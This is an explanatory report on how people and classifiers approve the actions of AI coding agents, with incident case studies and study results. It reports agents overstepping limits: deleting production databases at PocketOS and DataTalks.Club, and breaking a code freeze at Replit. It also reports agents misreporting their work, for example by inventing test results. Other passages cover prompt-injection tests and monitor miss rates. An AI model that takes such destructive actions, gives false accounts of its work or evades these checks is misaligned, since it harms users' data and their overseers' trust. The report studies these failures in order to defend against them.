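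Narrower rules help, but less than they appear to. If the user had approved only the first script by name, the second would have caused a prompt. But the agent can edit the first script, and the same command would then do something new without a prompt. A rule for "npm test" has the same weakness, since the project's package.json file determines what that command runs.

AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes standing approvals as moving human judgement from each action to the time the approval is granted. It recommends limiting each approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it possible to audit and revoke. High-risk operations should be excluded, or their approvals reconfirmed regularly. AWS advises against ever approving all future operations of one type, since this removes human oversight of that type.

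Approving a plan can also be a standing approval. When Claude Code presents a plan, the main "yes" option also switches the session to auto mode, or to bypass mode if the user started the session with that enabled, so one keypress decides both what the agent should build and who will check its commands. The user can instead choose to approve edits one at a time. Shift+Tab normally changes the mode, but at this prompt it approves the plan.

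### Automated review in Claude Code

By late 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code started in auto mode by default on every subscription plan. Anthropic sets out the order in which the harness handles each action. With some exceptions, it goes as follows:

1. The user's own rules apply first. An action that matches one runs, stops or causes a prompt.
2. Reading files and editing files in the working directory need no review, except for edits to protected files such as the shell's startup scripts.
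3. The classifier reviews everything else, which is mostly shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try something different.

Broad rules such as "allow all Python commands" would let the agent skip the third step, so Claude Code suspends them while auto mode is on. In the example, the script at step 150 would then go to the classifier. An investigator needs to know which mode was on at that moment, because the rule stays in the settings file either way.

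When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it described a classifier with two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and blocks whenever it is in doubt. The second reviews the actions the first has flagged, using written reasoning. On its own, the first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 6.6% of the real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With both stages, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overstepping cases. Anthropic thus accepted more than twice as many misses to reduce interruptions to about a twentieth.

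The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the output of the tools. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and malicious instructions in a file or web page don't reach it directly. But the classifier also lacks some relevant information. If Claude wrote the script at step 150 during the session, the classifier can judge its contents, because writing the file was a tool call. If the script was already in the project, the classifier may have little more than its name.

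Users can also give or withhold permission in conversation. Saying "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) does not clear a block unless the user also names the branch. Such an approval normally covers one action, so it is far narrower than "don't ask again". An instruction such as "don't push" lasts until the user lifts it, but Claude Code does not store it as a rule, so it can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation to save space. Zhong and colleagues trace 28 of their 290 reports to instructions lost this way.

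If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can't change either limit. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. In an unattended session, there is usually nobody to ask, so the action does not run and Claude moves on to something else.

On the tree, the fallback adds a human branch point after the classifier's, and the actions that reach it are much more likely to be harmful than ordinary ones. Suppose an agent attempts the same harmful action three times in a row, and the classifier has an independent 11% chance of missing each attempt. At least one attempt gets through about 30% of the time. Otherwise the user is asked, and if they approve 86% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, the harm happens about 90% of the time overall.

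That is a pessimistic estimate. The classifier would probably give similar verdicts on similar attempts, and Anthropic finds that Claude usually switches to a safer approach after a block. A user who knows that the classifier has just refused three times also has a reason to look carefully that the testers lacked. But the user may assume that the classifier is overcautious, and the experiment didn't include this kind of prompt.

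OpenAI has Codex stop the run automatically after repeated refusals, partly to prevent the agent from gaming the reviewer. This gives the tree a safe end state but leaves the work unfinished, whereas Claude Code's fallback lets the user decide the outcome.

OpenAI also reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. Like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's users, this figure does not show how many dangerous requests the reviewer catches. OpenAI measured safety separately, using partly synthetic data because its own employees' sessions contain too few dangerous actions. According to its *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI allows those employees to use only sandboxed modes, so the reviewer is not the only safeguard.

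Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, tested Claude Code's classifier against deliberate attacks by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic had never had access to some of these attacks. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent read. None of the attacks worked on three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% worked on Claude models in bypass mode, so the models resisted nearly all of them without the classifier, and the test gives little evidence of what the classifier added. With OpenAI's model in Codex, 19% of attacks worked with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, so attacks succeeded about a third as often with automated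 review. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

### How often people use standing approvals

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a shell allow-rule by hand, according to Anthropic, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

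Many of the handwritten rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent. It isn't clear whether those are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had a broad one. If they are shares of users with rules, about 24% of all active users had a broad one. Either way, the blanket approvals that AWS advises against were common.

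The 62% counts anybody who had ever used one of these options, so it can't serve as a probability in the tree. The figure for sessions is more useful. If harmful proposals were spread evenly over interactive sessions, at least a quarter would have occurred in sessions where almost nothing triggered a prompt, even before counting allow-rules. The invented tree's 40% for actions without a prompt is therefore plausible. But people may use bypass mode mainly for long sessions, which would raise the share, or mainly in disposable environments, which would reduce the harm.

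All of these figures predate the August 2026 change of default. They are more useful for investigating earlier incidents than for making forecasts about new users, whose actions now mostly go to the classifier.

### What the 290 reports show

Zhong and colleagues presented the largest public collection of coding agent incidents at the 2026 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles (SOSP). It includes 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 product forum threads, 18 blog posts and 11 entries from the US National Vulnerability Database. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32 and Copilot for 28. These counts can't show which product is safest, because the number of users of each is unknown.

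The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits in which somebody demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They worked out their categories by labelling 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its labels for those 100 against their own, reviewed the rest of its output, and refined the definitions. The final labels therefore depend partly on a language model and on what people chose to write in their reports.

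A report could have several causes. The harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168, for example by pursuing the wrong goal, and user review to 105. Six of those 105 involved both automatic approval and an uninformative prompt.

Even when auto-approval counts as a cause, a prompt might not have prevented the harm. If users had refused dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, prompts would have stopped about 11 of the 80 cases in which the user had let actions through automatically. People protecting their own files might refuse more often, but some of these users had switched prompts off because they faced hundreds in a session.

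The researchers found that agents had overwritten or otherwise changed files in 44% of the 207 incidents and exploits, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project directory.

Among the reports that allowed a judgement about recovery, 40% described unrecoverable damage (23% total loss and 17% partial loss), 29% described damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% described damage that was easy to repair. A tree that counts all recoverable damage as "undone" puts a day spent rebuilding files in the same category as a single command that restores them.

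Most users (83%) noticed the harm at once. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as inventing test results. An investigator therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's summary to establish what a command did.

### Reviewing changes before they become final

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets the agent act first and holds the results for review, so people can judge a command by its effects as well as its text. The agent works on what looks like the real disk, but YoloFS keeps every change separate until the user accepts it. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. At the end, the user sees the combined changes, and only the user can accept or discard them.

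Reading a secret cannot be reversed, so YoloFS still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. The prompt names a file instead of a command, and a "don't ask again" answer applies to that path, whatever program tries to open it. In the step-150 example, the user would get no prompt for the Python script, but the deletion would appear in the list of changes and the data would still exist on the real disk.

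The researchers first tested 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one that checks or packages code, secretly deleted or overwrote files. The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code. In some, the harmful code was in a readable script, and in others it was in a program whose source code was unavailable. Copilot and Claude Code without YoloFS each let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. Gemini let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in two. Codex asked in all 11 whether it could leave its sandbox, but its question did not mention the hidden effects.

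With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight of the 11 tasks. In the other three it treated the changes as normal, for example when a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it. YoloFS was still holding those changes, so a user could have rejected them. The study counts all 11 as prevented harm, but no people took part in the test. If users accepted harmful changes at the same 86% rate at which the testers accepted dangerous commands, harm would reach the disk in between two and three of the 11 tasks, still far fewer than the ten without YoloFS. Users might also accept fewer harmful changes than that, because a list of deleted files is easier to judge than an opaque command.

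The second test covered 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. An automated driver answered the prompts and chose "don't ask again" wherever it could, so each repeated question counted only once.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Times the user had to act, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
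| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS halved the interruptions in Claude Code without reducing the success rate, although Codex's sandbox interrupted the user just as rarely. On the event tree, such a system moves the person's decision from before the command to after it, when the command's effects are visible and still reversible. This works only for files on the user's machine, so YoloFS can't hold back an email or a command sent to a live database on another server.

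### How practitioners say they decide

Anthropic's figures show which settings people use but not why. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. They recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong views on the subject may be overrepresented.

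Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a share the researchers think is an underestimate. Most said they matched their attention to the risk: 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect.

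These answers are hard to reconcile with the behaviour of Anthropic's testers. People may overestimate their own care, as they did in the Android study. The testers also had nothing at stake, whereas the practitioners were describing their own work. The survey can't show which explanation is right because nobody observed what the practitioners approved.

In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 56.1% would never grant administrator rights, and 23.4% would never let it delete files. Limits like these suit a blocking rule better than a prompt, because the user has already decided. A limit the user hasn't set as a rule has no effect in bypass mode.

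One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex while it was debugging. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against software that learns from past approvals, since a user who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry rather than expressing a lasting preference. The same doubt applies to "don't ask again", which can turn a tired or hurried decision into a rule.

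### Rules that people write in advance

Setting rules before the work starts at least lets a person decide without being in the middle of a task. Yan tested whether this helps, using the same simulated day of errands that others supervised with a prompt for each action. A third group, of 35 people, first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

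They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most of their rules therefore left the branch point where it was. Across the group, the agent proposed 245 actions that went beyond the user's request:

- The "never" rules blocked 31.
- The "allow" rules let 15 run automatically.
- The other 199 caused a prompt, and people approved 133 of them.

Of the 245 overreaching actions in the group with rules, 148 ran, and a person had approved 133 of those at the time. This group blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once setup was included.

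The rules failed mainly because people who had them approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Selection may explain part of this gap, since the people who chose "never" no longer saw those prompts and were probably more cautious. But it can't explain the difference in the totals, which include the actions that "never" rules blocked.

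People who had just asked for a prompt may have felt the system was already protecting them, though they did not report feeling more in control than the others. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group after random assignment ended, so the groups could have differed from the start.

People had good reason to choose "ask", because three of the four categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions. A "never" rule for spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride they had requested as well as the lounge pass they hadn't. In the fourth category, private information, every action the agent proposed was unwanted, and 10 of the 35 people chose "never", more than for the other three categories combined.

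## Two losses of production data: one with no prompt, one with a person in the loop

A setting or a rule can take the person out of the event tree long before a harmful command appears. In early 2026, coding agents deleted the live databases of two small organisations, whose founders then published detailed accounts. At PocketOS, apparently nobody had a chance to refuse the deletion. At DataTalks.Club, the founder saw the command beforehand and let it run. Both organisations got their data back because their hosting companies still held copies that customers couldn't see.

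### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The fullest account of the data loss is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X on 25 April while he was still trying to recover the data. He wrote that the loss had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, also dates it to 24 April.

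Crane gives this sequence:

1. The code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.
3. It looked for an access token, a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
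4. It sent Railway one request, containing the token and the volume's ID.
5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, along with the backups attached to it. This took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could still reach was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

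Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), confirms the request, the token on the user's machine and the immediate deletion. Railway had good reason to dispute those facts, so its agreement makes them fairly secure. Crane is the only source for the first two steps, which cover the agent's assigned task and its reason for deleting anything.

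### Nobody was asked

Programs use Railway's API to control their hosting. According to Abdelwahab, the API runs any request that has a valid token. Automated deployment scripts depend on this because nobody is there to answer a confirmation prompt. On Railway's website, a person who deletes a volume has to confirm it, and Railway then waits 48 hours before deleting anything. The agent used the API, so Railway neither asked for confirmation nor waited. A customer, sungkhum, asked about the incident on Railway's support forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and a reply that appears to come from staff gives the same explanation.

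Cursor's part is less certain, because Crane doesn't state which of its run settings was on. A thread on Cursor's forum, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, lists the three that Cursor offered at the time:

- "Ask Every Time" would have produced a prompt for the command, and somebody at PocketOS would have had to approve it. Crane mentions nothing of the kind.
- "Run in Sandbox" should have stopped the request or led to a prompt. According to Cursor's documentation, sandboxed commands can't use the network by default, and the agent asks before running a command outside the sandbox. Commands on the user's allowlist skip both the sandbox and the question.
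- "Run Everything" fits Crane's account without further assumptions.

Most likely, therefore, somebody had already turned on a bypass mode, added an allowlist entry that covered the command, or opened the sandbox to the network. The sandbox would not have hidden the token from the agent either, since it lets the agent read the whole file system.

In the tree below, asterisks mark the path that the evidence supports.

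```
Agent proposes deleting the volume
├── Cursor asks a person → they approve or refuse
└── No prompt *
    ├── Token can't delete volumes → request fails
    └── Token has full access *
        ├── Railway asks for confirmation → a person can cancel
        └── No confirmation *
            ├── Railway waits 48 hours → a person can undo it
            └── Immediate deletion *
                ├── No copy survives → permanent loss
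                └── Railway restores a copy *
```

A person could have intervened at three of these branch points, but none of the three existed on the path the agent took at PocketOS. No human check failed because there wasn't one, so an investigator who classified the case as careless approval would be recording an error by people who were never asked to approve anything.

A prompt might not have prevented the loss. The command contained the word "volumeDelete", which should worry anyone who had asked for a routine task, but it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A person who assumed that the volume belonged to the test environment could easily have approved it. Most of Anthropic's testers approved commands that were more obviously dangerous, though they had less at stake.

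The 48-hour delay would have been a better safeguard. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so he would have had almost two days left to undo it, even if nobody had read a prompt. Railway extended the delay to its API within days.

Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, but an agent could do that too. Confirmation by text message or email, which he also suggests, is stronger as long as the agent can't read the person's messages.

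### What Crane and Railway disagree about

Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited, so every token has full control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or to one project and environment, but that this token had access to the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest way to create one produced the most powerful kind.

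Both may be right. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act, and Crane's complaint is mainly about what it can do there. A token restricted to the test environment would presumably have protected the production volume. But PocketOS needed its token to manage its services' domains, and Abdelwahab does not claim that a project token that could change a production domain would have been unable to delete a production volume. Of the four kinds of access he lists, he describes only the one for third-party apps as having granular permissions.

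They also disagree about the backups. Crane cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. In Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), both men confirm that the data was recovered. The recovery supports Railway on the outcome, but it doesn't show that a customer could have restored anything without Railway's help.

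The timing of the recovery is still unclear. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he got in touch with Crane on the Sunday, two days after the deletion. Crane's original post quotes a reply from Cooper but also complains that Cooper hasn't responded publicly. Most of the outage may therefore have been spent waiting for the right person at Railway to act, which neither side has explained. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reported no answer from either.

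### A cleanup at DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, hosted the course platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and managed it with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from written instructions. Terraform's state file lists the servers and databases it manages. "terraform plan" shows what would change, "terraform apply" makes the changes, and "terraform destroy" deletes everything in the state file.

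Grigorev published a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), in his newsletter. He later retold the story in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, which adds some details and changes others.

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website. Claude recommended keeping the new site's infrastructure separate. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so one Terraform setup covered both the new site and the live course platform.

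He was also working on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and planned to create about a hundred, when he expected five or six. Claude Code was in skip-permissions mode, which runs without prompts, so it began applying the plan before he had taken in the number. He noticed the long list and stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

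The cleanup went wrong in four steps:

1. Grigorev told Claude to delete only the duplicates. In the interview, he adds that he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first.
2. While Claude was deleting them one at a time, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and told Claude about it, so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
3. Claude unpacked the folder, and the old state file, which listed the whole course platform, replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
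4. Claude proposed to finish the job with "terraform destroy". He let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers. Grigorev found out when the course site stopped loading. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

### What he saw and what he thought it meant

Grigorev's two accounts differ on the wording of step 4. In the post-mortem, Claude announces that it will run "terraform destroy" because deleting the resources through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler. In the interview, he says Claude found the one-by-one method boring and asked whether it should run the command instead, and he thought, "Let's nuke it." An announced command runs unless the person interrupts, whereas a question normally waits for an answer. The session log would show which happened, but Grigorev hasn't published it.

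In either version, he knew which command was about to run and had a reason to accept it, since he believed that Terraform's list contained only the duplicates. That had been true a few minutes earlier, before Claude unpacked the old folder. At that point, the same command would have deleted what the interrupted "apply" had created without touching production.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. This mistake explains the duplicates but not the loss. Terraform could not delete the course platform while the state file was missing, and the danger began when the file arrived.

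Earlier the same evening, Grigorev had caught a different mistake when Terraform showed him a list that was far too long, and he stopped the agent, though a little late. At the second decision, he had only the agent's reason for choosing the command, which was sensible. He was like the inspector in Swain and Guttmann's assembly plant who stood beside the assembler and accepted the torque he was told. A count of the resources about to be deleted, or just the word "database", might well have stopped Grigorev.

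Before Terraform destroys anything, it normally lists the resources and waits for the user to type "yes". Its auto-approve option skips this wait, and Grigorev's timeline describes the destructive command as an "auto-approve" command. So probably neither Claude Code nor Terraform asked for confirmation. Terraform's prompt would have been far more useful, because Claude Code's would have shown little more than the command Grigorev had already accepted, and he would probably have approved it.

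Grigorev was in the loop in the sense that he was present, knew what was coming and could have stopped it. He mentioned skip-permissions mode only in connection with the earlier "apply", but if it was still on, the harness carried out the destruction without prompting him for approval.

### The same tree, with one difference

The two losses follow almost the same path:

| Branch point | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
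|---|---|---|
| Did the harness ask a person? | Apparently not | Probably not |
| Did anybody know the action was coming? | Not on Crane's account | **Yes, and he accepted it** |
| What gave the agent access? | A forgotten token with full access | A state file that the founder had just supplied |
| Did the service wait for confirmation? | No, its API never did | No, the command skipped the question |
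| Did the service block or delay deletion? | No | No |
| Did the data come back? | Yes, after about two days | Yes, after 24 hours |

The second row shows the difference between the two incidents. At DataTalks.Club, a person did judge this action, and judged it wrongly. That counts as a human miss, although people watching an agent work may miss things at a different rate than people who have to answer a prompt. Grigorev had one miss and one late catch that evening.

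Grigorev accepts responsibility and doesn't blame Claude. He writes that he removed the last safety layer by delegating "plan", "apply" and "destroy". His evidence suggests the layer would have worked only if he had read Terraform's list, because watching the agent was not enough.

### How the course data came back

Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS backed up the database every night at two. Then he found that the automatic backups had disappeared with the database. AWS support told him the deletion request had covered them too.

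He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and got a reply in about 40 minutes. AWS had a snapshot that wasn't visible in his account. Making it available took a phone call, an internal escalation and 24 hours. The restored database had 1,943,200 rows in its table of answers alone. He writes that the older courses would have been lost for good without that snapshot.

In both incidents, a single command removed the data and every backup the customer could see. Such backups protect against a failed disk but not against a deletion, so they aren't an independent safeguard.

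Most of Grigorev's later changes address this weakness. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, moved the state file to shared storage, and began keeping backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Each night a script restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a simple query on it. Few safeguards for agents come with this kind of evidence that they work, which plant analysts require before they credit a protection layer.

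He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and now reads each plan and runs it himself. By the time of the interview, he had separated the new site's Terraform project from the course platform's. He kept both in one AWS account because he works alone and didn't want the overhead. An agent that found the right credentials could still reach production, as the one at PocketOS did.

### Replit's code freeze

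A deletion in July 2025 lacked a different safeguard. Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was testing the coding agent of Replit, a company that helps people write software and also hosts it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent made unauthorised changes to live infrastructure and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Lemkin's posts, the project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to the live system.

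The freeze was an instruction that the software did not enforce, so the agent could still change the database. On an event tree, an instruction like this changes the probability that the agent proposes a harmful action, but it adds no branch point where someone or something can stop the action. Lemkin had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but that instruction produced a prompt only if the agent asked for approval.

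Crane writes that PocketOS's project configuration also contained explicit safety rules, and that Cursor's own instructions to the model forbade destructive commands unless the user requested them. The passage he quotes covers commands for git, the tool that tracks changes to code, but not requests to a hosting company. A program that enforced the rule exactly as written would have allowed the deletion, even though a careful reader would have understood the rule's intention.

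### The agents' own explanations

Crane and Lemkin both asked their agents what had happened, and the agents' replies were widely shared. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it hadn't checked this or read Railway's documentation. Replit's agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and panicked when its queries returned no results.

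These replies are weak evidence of cause. When asked to explain a mistake, a language model writes a plausible explanation from the conversation, which by then includes the damage and an angry user's messages. It has no separate memory of its reasons. Some of the agents in Zhong and colleagues' collection also gave false accounts of what they had done.

Parts of such a reply can still be useful because an investigator can check them. The session log would show whether the PocketOS agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request, but not whether it "guessed". Any reasoning in the log that the model wrote before the request would be better evidence of guessing than anything it wrote afterwards, though still not proof. "Panicking" is less useful than "guessed" because it names a human emotion and does not identify what in the software caused the deletion.

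The claim about guessing also affects the remedy. If the agent believed that the volume belonged to the test environment, a clear label might have prevented the deletion, but if it would have deleted any volume in its way, only a limit on its access would have helped. Crane's account doesn't show which was the case, but a token without permission to delete volumes would have prevented the deletion either way.

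### When each step is allowed and the sequence is not

Grigorev had allowed, or would have allowed, each step at DataTalks.Club. Copying the old folder was his idea, unpacking it was a natural way to compare the files, and using Terraform to delete what Terraform had created was sound practice. The harm came from the order of the steps. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local one, which is visible in the action itself. Their experiment with 80 volunteers tested what people need to see to catch cumulative violations.

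Their main example is an agent that reconciles suppliers' invoices for a user who wants the auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

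The malicious requests weren't all of this kind. In each of the four groups, 80 of the 120 were cumulative violations and 40 were local, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. The study's overall approval rates therefore describe a mixture. For the two most detailed interfaces, the study gives separate figures:

| Malicious requests approved | Full log in time order | Same facts plus a statement of the combined effect |
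|---|---|---|
| Local | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| In 12-step workflows | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Dependent on several earlier steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The categories overlap and the numbers are small, so the differences may be chance. With both interfaces, people approved cumulative violations more often than local ones, even though all the facts were on the screen. Stating the combined effect made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to convey the chain. Grigorev's loss was of that type, so even their best interface might not have prevented it.

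Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and less from arranging them. People answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly with a conventional prompt, 77% with the log, and 82% with the best interface. The improvement took more time and effort. At the median speed for the best interface, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, and people rated both detailed interfaces as much more demanding than the conventional one.

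The best interface had four elements, which translate fairly directly to the deletion at DataTalks.Club:

| Element of the interface | What Grigorev would have needed to see |
|---|---|
| The user's original restriction, word for word | Delete only the new duplicates |
| The exact action | "terraform destroy", and the state file it would use |
| The earlier steps that matter | The agent had just replaced that state file with the one from the old laptop |
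| The combined effect | The command will delete the live course database |

The interface showed the effect without calling it a violation, so people still had to compare it with the restriction themselves. It took its facts from a separate program that recorded what the agent did, never from the agent's description, whereas Grigorev had only his agent's description.

Hossain and colleagues want an approval to cover only the exact arguments the person saw, with a new review if they change. For Terraform, the approval would also have to cover the contents of the state file. The command "terraform destroy" was the same before and after the file changed, so a check on the command alone would not have detected the change.

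A prompt like this also depends on software that works out the combined effect of the agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues tested theirs without any people, on 120 recorded situations in which the agent was about to break the user's restriction. It flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when they removed its memory of earlier steps. An attacker who adapted to the software reduced the 69 to 60.

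The researchers also let the program block actions by itself. Harm then occurred in 6 of 120 malicious runs with one agent, down from 52, and in 7 of 120 with another, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Both agents used small models, and the program had a record of every step, which real tools may not supply. When part of the record was missing, blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to about 77%.

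On those figures, blocking did more than any of the prompts. It reduced harm by almost 90%, while the best interface cut unsafe approvals by a little more than half compared with the conventional one, though the two results come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable. Hossain and colleagues propose letting the program block what it can recognise and sending only the uncertain cases to a person, with the missing evidence stated. They haven't tested how well people judge those cases, which would be the hardest requests in the sequence.

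## Repeated review of agents' pull requests

When an agent changes shared code, a person often gets another chance to stop the change after the agent's commands have run. The agent or its user opens a pull request, which proposes a set of changes to a project, and people can read the changes before somebody merges them into the project's main code. Reviewers on GitHub, a code-hosting site, can comment, approve or request changes, according to its page *About pull request reviews*.

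On an event tree, pull request review is a human branch point that comes after the permission prompt. The reviewer sees a finished change instead of a single command, and the main code is still intact. But the review can only stop harm that would come from merging the code. It could not have saved the databases at PocketOS or DataTalks.Club, because the commands that destroyed them took effect as soon as they ran.

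### Who reviews the agent's work

The reviewer is often the person who was already supervising the agent. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in 2,860 public GitHub projects. These are the average shares per project:

| Who examined the pull request | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
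| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only its author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) has a similar result for merging. Among merged pull requests, the account that submitted the pull request also merged it in 77.5% of agent-written cases and 57.6% of human-written ones.

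Agarwal and colleagues point out that their figures support opposite conclusions. If the agent is the author, the person who invoked it is an independent reviewer, and about 65% of agent-written pull requests get independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent is a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the share of agent-written pull requests that get independent review falls to about 25%.

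### Seven months of reviews

In their preprint *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked whether people become more lenient as they review more agent-written code. They compared the earliest and latest reviews by each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The data cover 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
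|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rates look low compared with the 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts because more than half of these reviews were only comments. Among reviews that either approved or requested changes, the approval rate rose from 71% to 88%.

The rise is smaller when each person's reviews are split in half, from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second.

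The approval rate for agent-written pull requests rose from 30.7% at the start of the year to 41.7% by July. In the same projects, the rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

### Earned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code deserved more trust, they may have approved pull requests to clear growing backlogs, or they may have habituated and stopped looking closely because the earlier pull requests had been fine. Yu and colleagues favour habituation combined with a growing workload.

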